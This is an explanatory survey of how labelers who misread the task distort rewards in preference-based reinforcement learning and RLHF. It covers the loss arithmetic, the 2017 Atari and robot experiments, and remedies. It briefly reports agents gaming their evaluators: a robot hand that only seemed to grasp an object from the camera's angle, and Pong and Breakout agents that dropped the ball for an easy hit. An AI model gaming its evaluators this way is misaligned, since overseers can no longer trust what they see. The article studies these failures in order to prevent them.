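# Labelers who misunderstand the task in preference-based reinforcement learning, and how studies have tried to prevent it

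## How a misread task becomes a wrong reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of two behaviors is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the behavior of the system (the "agent"), and the agent learns by trial and error to score as highly as it can. For many tasks nobody can write that rule, because people can recognize a good backflip or a good summary but cannot easily define one in code. Researchers instead show people pairs of behaviors, ask which is better, and estimate the reward function from the answers. When the agent is a language model, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

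Some labelers are researchers judging their own agent. Others are contractors, crowd workers or students who know only what the researchers tell them about the task. If they misunderstand it, the agent cannot correct the error, because the labels are its only information about the goal. A labeler who has misread the task can be careful, honest and consistent and still train the agent to do the wrong thing.

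### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out what became the most common design and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. The agent acts in its environment according to a policy, its rule for choosing actions, which may be random at first. A program cuts short segments from the recording, one or two seconds long in 2017, and shows them to a labeler in pairs. The labeler picks the better segment, declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The program uses all the choices so far to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a reward to every step and so predicts which segment a labeler would choose. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible. Labelers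 compare segments of the new policy's behavior, and the process repeats.

In the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", labelers judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and a reward model trained on their judgments scored the rest. A labeler's mistaken idea of the goal therefore affects rewards far beyond the clips they judged. Labelers keep judging new behavior during training, but this doesn't correct the error if the same people still misunderstand the task. Someone who thinks only speed matters will keep approving as a robot gets faster and clumsier.

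### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into numbers the algorithm needs a preference model, an assumption about how a person's goals lead to choices between segments. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A. The probability that a labeler prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

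The probability that A wins depends only on the gap R(A) − R(B). A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means A wins 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2.2 means 90 percent. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

The algorithm looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices least surprising. Formally, it minimizes the cross-entropy loss

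loss = − Σ [ m(A) ln P(A over B) + m(B) ln P(B over A) ]

where the sum runs over all labeled pairs, m(A) is 1 if the labeler chose A, 0 if the labeler chose B, and one half for a tie, and m(B) is 1 − m(A). The loss depends on choices and predicted rewards. It has no term for what the researchers wanted.

### A robot that should stay upright

Suppose a robot's first priority is to stay upright and its second is to move fast, the same priorities the 2017 contractors had for one of their simulated robots. If the robot moves fast but falls in clip X, and moves slowly but stays upright in clip Y, the labeler should choose Y.

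Now let a share q of the labels come from people who think that only speed counts. They choose X and everybody else chooses Y. For this pair the loss is smallest when the model's probability for Y equals the share of labels that favor Y, which is 1 − q. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the fitted gap:

R(Y) − R(X) = ln((1 − q) / q)

| Share of labels that count only speed (q) | Fitted gap in favor of Y | Standard error, 100 labels | Standard error, 10,000 labels |
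| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

At 60 percent, the reward model rewards the robot for falling over at speed, and a good reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to do it.

Even a minority of misreaders can distort the reward. At q = 0.3, Y still beats X, but by much less than it should. Suppose the reward model adds up credit for speed and credit for staying upright. In another clip, the robot also falls, but it runs enough faster than in X to earn one more unit of reward. That clip loses to Y at q = 0.1 but beats it at q = 0.3. Falling can therefore earn more reward than staying upright if the robot runs fast enough.

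More labels do not help, because going from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error to a tenth but does not change the gap. If 60 percent of labelers misread the task, the gap is −0.41. With 100 labels, that is only about two standard errors from zero, which leaves a little doubt about whether the robot should fall. With 10,000 labels, it is about 20 standard errors from zero, so the data appear to show conclusively that the robot should fall.

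### Why random error is less dangerous

Suppose instead that every labeler understands the task but misjudges 30 percent of the pairs, independently of the others. Three labelers judge each pair and the majority decides. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With five labelers, it is right 84 percent of the time. But if all three labelers read the same ambiguous sentence as meaning speed alone, they will all choose X, and voting will not correct the error.

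When only some labelers have misread the task, voting favors the more common reading. If 30 percent of a large pool count only speed and the researchers draw three labelers at random for each pair, the majority again picks Y 78 percent of the time. If 60 percent count only speed, voting lowers the share of right answers from 40 percent to 35 percent.

The standard algorithms allow for occasional mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the labeler answers at random, because people make some mistakes however clear the difference is. In the robot example with 60 percent misreaders, this correction makes the error slightly worse, moving the fitted reward gap from −0.41 to −0.45. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a more general device, a "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the reward gap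 and runs from zero upward. At zero the labeler chooses at random; at high values the labeler almost never picks the worse option. This scale can represent a careless labeler but not a careful one with the wrong goal, because reliably preferring the worse option would require a negative coefficient.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) does similar arithmetic for a milder shift and extends it to the policy. The paper offers a hypothesis about labelers under stress, with illustrative numbers, but the algebra applies to anything that pushes a share of labels one way. If 20 percent of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 and the fitted reward gap moves by 0.12. Training can amplify this small change. RLHF typically maximizes reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, and in the ideal solution a gap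 of 0.12 multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shared conditions can make a dataset look more reliable than it is. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF labelers, but those who learned the task from the same instruction sheet seem likely to show it.

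A misreading can also go unnoticed because the usual check is researcher-labeler agreement, which is how often a labeler and a researcher choose the same option. A labeler who counts only speed, when the researcher also cares about balance, still agrees with the researcher wherever both robots stay on their feet. If speed and balance conflict in one pair out of five, agreement is still 80 percent, but all the errors are in the pairs that would have taught the robot which of the two matters more.

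### Wrong labels with other causes

Labelers can give wrong labels for reasons other than misunderstanding the task. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) reviews how real labelers differ from the simulated ones researchers often use to test their algorithms. It lists misunderstanding separately from response bias, fatigue, motivation and distraction, which is useful because the remedies differ.

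A labeler in a hurry may click the same side every time, a habit that survey researchers call straightlining. If the program shuffles the sides, these errors favor neither option on average, and explaining the goal again will not stop them. But unreliable labelers can also give systematically different ratings from reliable ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who had rated how harmful various prompts were on a 100-point scale. The more inconsistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out unreliable labelers therefore changes the average rating as well as the noise.

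Honest disagreement is hard to tell from misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeler may read as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and another as "actionable". They argue that these labelers are answering different questions and that the criteria need better wording. Labelers who read the word the same way and still disagree have different values, and in that case it may be right to train for different users separately. The usual quality checks cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same question twice catches the labeler who rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions, but not one who reads "helpful" as "informative" every time. To detect consistent misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing labelers about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups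 of labelers treat the same item differently.

A labeler can misread the task only if the researchers have decided what they want. With the robot, they have a definite goal in mind, so a labeler who departs from it is wrong. If they ask for "helpful" answers without deciding what "helpful" means, labelers who interpret the word differently aren't making an error.

Some labelers understand the goal and the question but cannot see what happened. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The labelers could not judge depth on a flat video. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue. A better description of the goal would not have helped, since the labelers already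 wanted the hand to grasp the object. Their errors were still all in the same direction, and training pushed the agent toward them because looking right from that camera angle earned the reward. Consistent errors are therefore a reason to suspect that labelers misread the task, but they don't prove it.

### What a labeler can misread

In the robot example, the labeler has the wrong idea of what the agent should achieve. Labelers can also know the goal but misread the question. When asked which clip is better, they may judge what happens in each clip, how promising the agent's position is at the end, or how much the agent has improved since yesterday. The 2017 contractors had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often reward progress, or behavior that may lead to the right behavior later. This breaks the assumption behind Christiano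 and colleagues' use of the Bradley-Terry formula, where R(A) adds up only the rewards inside the segment. It isn't always harmful, because credit for partial progress can make a task easier to learn.

A labeler may also be mistaken about the agent or its environment. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers labelers who are wrong about what the agent can do. A labeler who wrongly thinks the agent can complete a risky move will prefer the segment that contains it. Underestimating the agent leads to needless caution. In both cases the labeler may understand the goal perfectly, so a test of the goal alone would pass this labeler, as well as the one who misread the question.

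### Remedies in use

For misunderstandings, Kaufmann and colleagues list three remedies from earlier work:

- In-person studies, where an experimenter can correct a mistake on the spot. They cite a 2018 study by Basu, Singhal and Dragan and a 2020 study by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, both from robotics.
- Extensive written guidelines. Here they cite Christiano and colleagues, the 2020 work on summaries by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, and the 2022 work on instruction-following language models by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues.
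- Real-time feedback to labelers, with a chat in which they can ask questions. The examples are again the 2020 work on summaries and the 2022 work on instruction-following.

Kaufmann and colleagues do not report that any of the cited studies measured how many misunderstandings its remedy prevented, and they ran no comparison themselves. The 2017 guidelines were hardly "extensive", since the contractors got a description of one or two sentences for each task. For the general claim that guidelines improve labels, Kaufmann and colleagues cite two studies from the 2000s in which people marked names and technical terms in text, a very different task from judging an agent's behavior. They also warn that introductory examples can anchor labelers, so a badly chosen example might itself cause a misreading. In-person work is a plausible remedy, because an experimenter in the room can notice confusion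 that would go unnoticed when labelers use a web form, but in 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no RLHF study that compared feedback quality in supervised and remote settings.

### What papers report about training labelers

Papers seldom describe these remedies, which makes them hard to compare across studies. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, drew a random sample of 200 machine learning papers from 2013 to 2018, across many disciplines, and checked what each disclosed about its data. Forty-five appeared to have collected new labels from people. Of these, only 7 (16 percent) gave any detail of how the labelers were trained, while 21 (47 percent) reported written definitions or examples for labelers to consult.

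Training counted only if labelers practiced the task with interactive feedback before the main work began, either by hearing what they got wrong or by being able to ask questions. A video or a detailed manual did not count. This is close to the distinction between written guidelines and live help in the list of remedies. An earlier study in the same line, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), covered papers that used Twitter data and found that nearly the same share reported training (11 papers, or 15 percent). It did not treat the low figure as alarming, because many labeling tasks need no special training. Researchers may also have trained their labelers without reporting it.

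Neither study was about reinforcement learning. The closest recent evidence comes from research on language technology. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting had improved but remained uneven. Papers frequently reported how they recruited labelers and how much material the labelers covered, but often left out how they trained them. The gaps were worst in studies where people judged the output of models, as RLHF labelers do.

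*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that industrial RLHF is closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a finished model behaves as the instructions to its labelers specified.

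## Atari games and simulated robots in 2017: short written instructions and five minutes of play

Christiano and colleagues wanted an agent that non-experts could teach, so they hired contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm. The contractors compared clips from seven Atari games and from eight robots in a physics simulator, most of which had to move to the right or keep something balanced. They made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They averaged three to five seconds per pair, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

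Programmers had already written a score for each of these tasks. The agents never saw these scores, but Christiano and colleagues used them to evaluate the trained agents and to build a synthetic labeler, a program that picks whichever of two clips has the higher score. Because a synthetic labeler cannot misunderstand the task, comparing agents trained on its labels with agents trained on contractors' labels gives a rough idea of how much human labelers help or hurt.

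Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screen and hid the signals that a life or a game had ended, so that the agent could learn the goal only from the labelers. They also dropped the robots' penalty for large torques, because people watching a video cannot see torque. This removed one source of disagreement between the labelers and the robots' score without having to explain torque to the labelers.

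### The instruction sheets

The contractors got about a page of general rules for the robots and another for the games, with a sentence or two on each task. Under both sets of rules, they were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only what they saw. Otherwise, a contractor might misread the question and favor a player who has more lives left or has reached a later level, which would credit the actions in the clip for earlier success. The Atari rules explicitly excluded both considerations.

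*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, described the labeler's job slightly differently, as picking the clip that best shows steps toward the goal. A labeler who reads the task that way may well reward a promising position, which the contractors had written instructions to ignore.

Before labeling a game, contractors had to play it online for five minutes, because short clips often do not show what a game is about. In Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine that shoots fish and must not run out of air. Someone who has only seen two-second clips might mistake surfacing for a retreat, which five minutes of play would probably correct. But the instructions contain no quiz or other check on whether contractors had played the game or what they had learned.

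The simulated robots can't be played like the Atari games, so their instruction sheet relied on definitions and ranked priorities. For the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, contractors first compared how the center of the robot moved to the right and used its height only to break a near tie. For the four-legged Ant, they first compared how well it stayed upright and used speed as the tiebreaker. A contractor who assumed that falling was always worse would have judged the Ant correctly but wrongly preferred a Walker that stood still to one that lunged forward and fell. The sheet also said which joint counts as the center of the Hopper and of the Walker, presumably because a leg can swing forward while the robot stays in place.

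The instructions for two of the simulated robots covered how to judge performance that changes during a clip. The Reacher is an arm that should keep its tip close to a target, and contractors read that being near for a while and then far is worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. The double pendulum had a similar rule. Without such a rule, a labeler might judge a clip by its best moment or its last one.

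The Atari instructions had two entries for Enduro, a racing game. In the normal version, the player should pass as many cars as possible. In "even mode", passing a car is a mistake, and the player should stay level with the others. A labeler who noticed only the game's name would have wrongly favored passing cars in even mode, but the authors labeled that version themselves.

Under the written instructions, contractors could also answer "tie" if the clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. The program discards only the "can't tell" answers, so a confused contractor who clicks "tie" pushes the predicted rewards for the two clips closer together. For the games, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to use "can't tell" as little as possible, which reduces discarded labels but may encourage guessing.

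A short list of questions and answers covered one ambiguity in the task, how to judge a clip that starts after the player has died. Contractors were to treat it as average play, but to count it as bad if it might contain even one frame of the death. The other answers were about schedules and error messages. The sheets named a person to contact on Slack, but only if a contractor had been out of clips for more than a couple of minutes, not for questions about what a task meant.

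### Results for the robots

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the real score on all eight robot tasks. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. This range reflects more than the contractors' labeling, because one author labeled the Reacher and Cheetah tasks when time ran short. Christiano and colleagues attributed irregular progress on the Hopper task to a contractor who departed from the labeling schedule.

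The Ant was the exception, since human labels clearly beat synthetic ones there. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the contractors were told to prefer an upright robot, a form of reward shaping, which means giving credit for steps toward the goal. The contractors put posture before speed in every comparison. The programmers' score also included a bonus for staying upright, but only as one term in a sum, and it proved less useful.

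Of the 2017 results, the Ant result comes closest to showing that instructions matter. One sentence in the written instructions seems to have changed the learned reward enough to improve the agent, even when measured by the original score. A badly chosen sentence could therefore do comparable damage. But this explanation for the improvement remains a plausible guess, because nobody trained an Ant on labels from contractors who had not read the sentence.

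### Results for the games

On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40 percent fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with others working on the same agent, or labeled at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the game. They do not mention misunderstanding separately, although two contractors who understood a task differently would also look inconsistent.

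Training with human labels went worst in Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their color. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human labels it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout.

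A later study offers some support for the idea that contractors couldn't see enough. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, continued the work with new contractors and a different learning algorithm. In Qbert, their human labels failed to capture small differences over short stretches of play, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. A contractor who understands Qbert can still miss that in a 1.7-second clip. Longer clips might have helped. Christiano and colleagues had noticed that people need some time to understand the situation in a short clip, and that longer Atari clips are often easier to compare, but they kept clips short because longer ones yielded less information per frame.

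In Enduro, the agent trained on the contractors' labels outperformed one that the same algorithm trained on the real score. An agent that tries actions at random hardly ever passes another car, so it rarely learns that passing is good. Synthetic labels based on the score have the same weakness, but the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing a car.

The written instructions gave the goal as passing as many cars as possible and told contractors to judge only what the clip showed. Under a strict reading, catching up with a car does not count as passing it. The instructions provided the useful shaping for the Ant, but here the contractors seem to have provided it by reading the instructions generously. The benefit also depended on the algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues list an Enduro score of 0 for the 2017 agent with 5,500 synthetic labels and 1,600 for their own agent with 6,800.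 Their agent explored better, so it could make progress with synthetic labels, and generous labeling had less room to help.

### Researchers as labelers

The best-known result of the 2017 work is the Hopper's backflip, a behavior for which no score existed. Teaching it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI reported that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same behavior and got a less elegant flip. Two other new behaviors were running on one leg, which the Cheetah learned after 800 comparisons, and keeping level with traffic, which the Enduro car learned after about 1,300.

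Leike and colleagues wrote that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert can be enough to train the system, and gave the backflip as an example of what it can learn. But the authors provided the labels for all three new behaviors. The experiments therefore show that a researcher can teach an agent a behavior no one has written a score for, but not that a contractor can do so from a researcher's explanation.

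When researchers label their own clips, the labeler can't misunderstand what they want. They also don't have to spell out in writing whether a full rotation matters more than a clean landing. But this is practical only when few labels are needed. By a rough count, the researchers answered 4,400 of the 47,000 comparisons in the 2017 experiments, which is four to six hours of work at the contractors' pace. The rest would have taken another 36 to 59 hours.

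Newer algorithms have made it easier for researchers to label the data themselves. In *PEBBLE* (2021), the Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, which a person can answer in a few minutes, so there is little reason to recruit strangers and write instructions for them. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed the literature from 2012 to 2024 and found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves, according to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026).

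Two robotics papers from 2025 continue the practice. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the authors compared 1.5-second clips using ranked tiebreakers much like those of 2017. For a walking robot, they looked first at how stably it stood, then at how fast or smoothly it moved, then at its posture. The instructions name the matching term of the programmed reward beside each step. Labelers who follow such a list do by hand roughly what a synthetic labeler does, so their success is weak evidence of how well people would do if they had to form their own idea of the goal.

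In *STAIR* (2025), the labelers were again the authors, who knew the tasks well. They compared one-second clips of a robot arm opening doors, drawers and windows, and tended to prefer whichever clip came from later in the task. The written guidance described a finished state, such as a door that stays fully open, so a clip of an open door fit it better than a clip of skillful pulling. Preferring the open door is reasonable but teaches the arm little about how to open one. The sample was only 20 comparisons per task, but it suggests that even experts can follow a description of the goal and give labels of limited use. *STAIR* addresses this by pairing clips from the same stage of the task, so that labelers are less likely to prefer a clip just because it shows more progress.

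### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels take about five hours of work, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage. Training the agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost $25. They argued that because labor and computing costs were already so close, reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

The labor figure is a minimum because it is based on one answer every 3.6 seconds without a break and excludes recruitment and the time spent writing instructions. Ibarz and colleagues used a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which the same 5,000 labels would cost $48.

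At these wages, five minutes of play costs about 60 cents per contractor. An hour of training for each of five contractors would have cost as much as all 5,000 labels. The total rises with the number of contractors who share the work, since each needs a separate introduction.

### How far the evidence goes

Every human-feedback curve in the 2017 results comes from a single training run, while the synthetic curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. This matters because reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs with identical settings on a simulated Cheetah, using the learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots. When the experimenters split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed significantly.

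In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz described the same problem in a rebuilt version of the 2017 system. The agent had once learned to move a dot to the middle of a square, but it succeeded in only one of three reruns with the same settings. Luck could partly explain both the Ant's advantage and the failure in Qbert.

Christiano and colleagues also used only one version of the instructions. No group of contractors skipped the five minutes of play or worked without tiebreakers, and nobody measured how often contractors and authors chose the same clip. The sheets look sensible, and most of the agents learned their tasks, so the contractors cannot have been badly wrong about most of them. It is unknown how much the sheets contributed to this, since an instruction like "Move to the right as fast as possible" is hard to misread anyway.

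The efficiency figures are also not enough to tell whether contractors misread the task or were careless. If labelers understood the task perfectly but gave the wrong answer on 15 percent of closely matched pairs, at random, each label would carry about half as much information. Either problem, or a mixture of the two, could therefore make human labels half as efficient as synthetic ones.

The reward model's 10 percent allowance for random answers offers only limited protection. Ibarz and colleagues, who kept it, give the formula. If P is the probability that the reward model assigns to a choice, the algorithm uses

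P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

in the loss. P′ can never leave the range from 0.05 to 0.95, so one wrong answer on an obvious pair adds at most ln(1/0.05), or about 3, to the loss. Without the allowance, the same answer would add about 10 if the model saw a reward gap of 10, and a few slips could distort the whole reward.

The allowance for random answers can also absorb a few wrong labels from contractors who misread the task. With 10 percent of answers assumed random and half of those right by chance, the model allows for 5 percent wrong answers on an obvious pair, whatever their cause. Suppose one contractor in five has misread the task and everyone contributes equally. On pairs where the misreading leads to the wrong answer, 80 percent of the labels are right. Solving 0.9 P + 0.05 = 0.8 gives P = 0.83 and a reward gap of 1.6, even though the contractors would have been unanimous if they had all understood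 the task.

Ibarz and colleagues found both kinds of error in their experiments. Their contractors made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of pairs, and when the researchers added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance in most games hardly dropped. In Pong and Breakout, however, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, although they too were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The agent learned that it was sometimes worth dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

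## Robot studies with the experimenter present, and interfaces that replace part of that help

Nobody was with the contractors to notice that they were rewarding hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout. In an in-person session, an experimenter can explain the task, watch the labeler judge a few practice pairs, answer questions immediately, and ask about any odd choice before the real labeling begins. If a labeler keeps preferring the clip in which the robot falls, the experimenter can pause the session and find out why.

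An experimenter who offers to answer questions helps labelers who know they are confused, but labelers who have misread the task usually think they understand it. To notice the misunderstanding, the experimenter has to watch their choices or ask for their reasons.

### Driving studies with no wrong goal

Kaufmann and colleagues present in-person work as a remedy, citing two robotics studies. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) ran what they call an in-lab study with ten students, who all had at least a year of driving experience. Each student answered 40 questions about pairs of drives by a simulated car. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019, proceedings published in 2020) recruited 15 people for two simulations, a car in traffic and a robot that tosses a capsule into a basket. Another 12 people judged a Fetch, a mobile robot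 with an arm, as it reached for an object among obstacles. The paper does not state that the sessions were in person, though the use of a real robot suggests that at least some were.

Neither paper reports a misunderstanding that an experimenter found or corrected. Basu and colleagues describe no briefing. Bıyık and colleagues describe one preliminary step. To encourage consistent judgments, they had participants rank the features of the behavior, which were described in plain language. For the car, the features were keeping to a lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car.

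The participants also had no goal to misread, because both teams wanted to learn each person's own preferences. A participant who cared only about speed was right by definition. Participants could still misread the question or the scene, for example by judging the wrong car. But the two studies cannot show that an experimenter's presence keeps labelers from pursuing the wrong goal, so they only weakly support it as a remedy.

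In a later experiment with the same driving simulator, described in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had 15 licensed drivers answer 100 questions that adapted to their earlier answers, then 75 standard ones. Adding a learned feature to the hand-written ones improved predictions of the standard answers for 14 of the 15, by 2 to 21 percent. One participant, user 13, had chosen many drives in which the car moved backward, and the reward based on hand-written features alone made the car start by reversing. User 13 may have wanted to let the other car go ahead, mistaken the direction of travel, or clicked carelessly. The paper does not explain the choices or say whether anyone watched the participants. An experimenter could probably have learned the reason by asking user 13 during the session.

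Katz and colleagues had partly guarded against strange answers by defining every hand-written feature so that more of it was better and allowing no negative weights. Speed or heading could therefore get little or no weight, but driving the wrong way could not increase the reward. Such limits help only against goals that researchers can rule out in advance. They would not exclude the answers of a labeler who ranks speed above balance, because both are reasonable things to want.

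### Asking labelers for their reasons

In half of their questions, Basu and colleagues asked participants which drive they preferred and also which feature was most responsible for the preference. Participants chose from seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and a preference for the right lane. The researchers did this to learn the reward from fewer questions, but the answers could also expose a labeler who is pursuing the wrong goal.

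Basu and colleagues model the probability that a person names feature f as

P(f) = exp(β w(f) D(f)) / Σ exp(β w(i) D(i))

where w(f) is the weight the person gives the feature, D(f) is how much the two clips differ in it, and β measures how reliably the person identifies the right feature. The sum runs over all the features.

In the earlier example, the robot should stay upright first and move fast second. Suppose clip A is better than clip B by one unit on both balance and speed, and β is 1. A labeler who understands the task gives balance a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, while one who misreads it gives balance 0 and speed 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose A with probabilities of 98 and 95 percent, so the choice barely helps to tell them apart. But the labeler who misreads the task names speed as the reason 95 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the other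 labeler. An answer of "speed" therefore multiplies the odds of a misreading by eight.

Asking for reasons could therefore reveal a misreading even on pairs where the labeler and the researcher agree, which the usual agreement check can't do. But someone would have to compare the reasons with the intended goal. The algorithm in the 2018 study treats every reason as further evidence of what the person wants. This suits personal preferences, but when the task is fixed, a labeler who misread it would teach the algorithm the wrong goal faster by giving reasons.

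The extra question seems to have helped the participants. Basu and colleagues trained two rewards per person, one from 20 plain comparisons and one from 20 comparisons with reasons, and showed the resulting drives side by side in ten new scenes. Participants chose the drive learned with reasons 74 percent of the time. They also agreed strongly (6.3 on a 7-point scale) that giving reasons helped them compare drives.

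In a pilot with a few people, the estimated reliability of the comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65 when people were also asked for their reasons. For a pair with a reward gap of 0.5, that corresponds to a rise from 69 to 94 percent correct. Basu and colleagues point out that the program also selected different pairs when people were asked for reasons. Those clips differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare.

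Participants could skip a feature question if they were unsure. In simulations, this option led the algorithm to assign a probability of 0.8, rather than 0.6, to rewards close to the true one.

The method needs features that researchers can explain in words. A neural network that learns a reward directly from video has no list of such features, but researchers could still write one for the labelers and use the answers only to check their understanding.

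### Easier questions

Some confusion comes from the choice of clips rather than from the instructions. Suppose a program has to find out how fast a user wants a household robot to move, between 0 and 10 meters per second. Under volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions at the time, the program might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better because the answer would split the range in half, even though hardly anyone could see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical clips would get the best possible score under this method.

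They selected questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the goal)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average is over all the goals the person might have. The first term is large when the program cannot predict the answer, and the second is large when people would be unsure of the answer even though they know what they want. For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are close to 1 bit, so the gain is close to zero. For 2 against 8, people who like slow robots and people who like fast ones are both sure of their answers, so the second term is close to zero and the gain is close to 1 bit.

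Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Without extra instruction, they rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also said less often that they could not tell the clips apart, and they preferred the behavior learned from these questions.

Easier questions mainly reduce random error. A labeler who thinks that only speed counts will also find 2 against 8 easy and answer it confidently. Adaptive selection might even hide the misreading, because after several answers that favor speed, the program assigns a high probability to speed mattering most, and testing this again would add less information.

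Bıyık and colleagues also tried, only in simulations, a rule that favors pairs in which one feature differs much more than the rest. Such pairs could also help with misreadings, because they make it easier to see what the labeler is responding to. If two clips differ only in balance, a labeler who ignores balance has no basis for choosing.

A question can be informative and still confuse people. Katz and colleagues show a pair of drives generated by information gain. In one, the car repeatedly crashes into another car, and in the other, it leaves the road and backs up. A participant might reasonably wonder what the researchers are asking. Katz and colleagues instead used pairs in which each drive was the best one under some plausible set of weights, so that both looked like attempts to drive.

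### Showing labelers what they overlook

Talking with labelers can show researchers what information an interface should provide. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people first compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. They then watched recordings of their screens and explained what they had been thinking. One participant had treated knocking over a can as a serious failure, assuming that the robot could not pick it up afterwards, but changed this priority after seeing the robot do so. Another had missed a minor collision. Many did not know how long the arm's path usually was, so they had trouble deciding how much its length should count.

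Lyu and colleagues then built a system, also called FARPLS, that supplies some of this information during labeling. Buttons take the labeler to moments such as a collision or the release of the can. A chart shows how an unusual value, such as a very long path, compares with the other recordings. Labelers start with pairs that differ widely, so that they see the range of behavior early. About every ten pairs, the program repeats an earlier one, then displays a message that praises the labeler for being careful if the two answers match, or suggests a break if they don't.

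In the main experiment, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. FARPLS users gave the same answer to 89 percent of the repeats, compared with 79 percent in the plain group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also took 39 percent longer, 31 minutes instead of 23.

Of the 21 people with the plain interface, 18 overlooked the robot's power use, 14 the force of contact and 8 the orientation of the can and gripper. Nobody overlooked collisions. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence or in how strongly they suspected they had missed important details. Asking participants whether everything is clear may therefore not reveal what they have overlooked.

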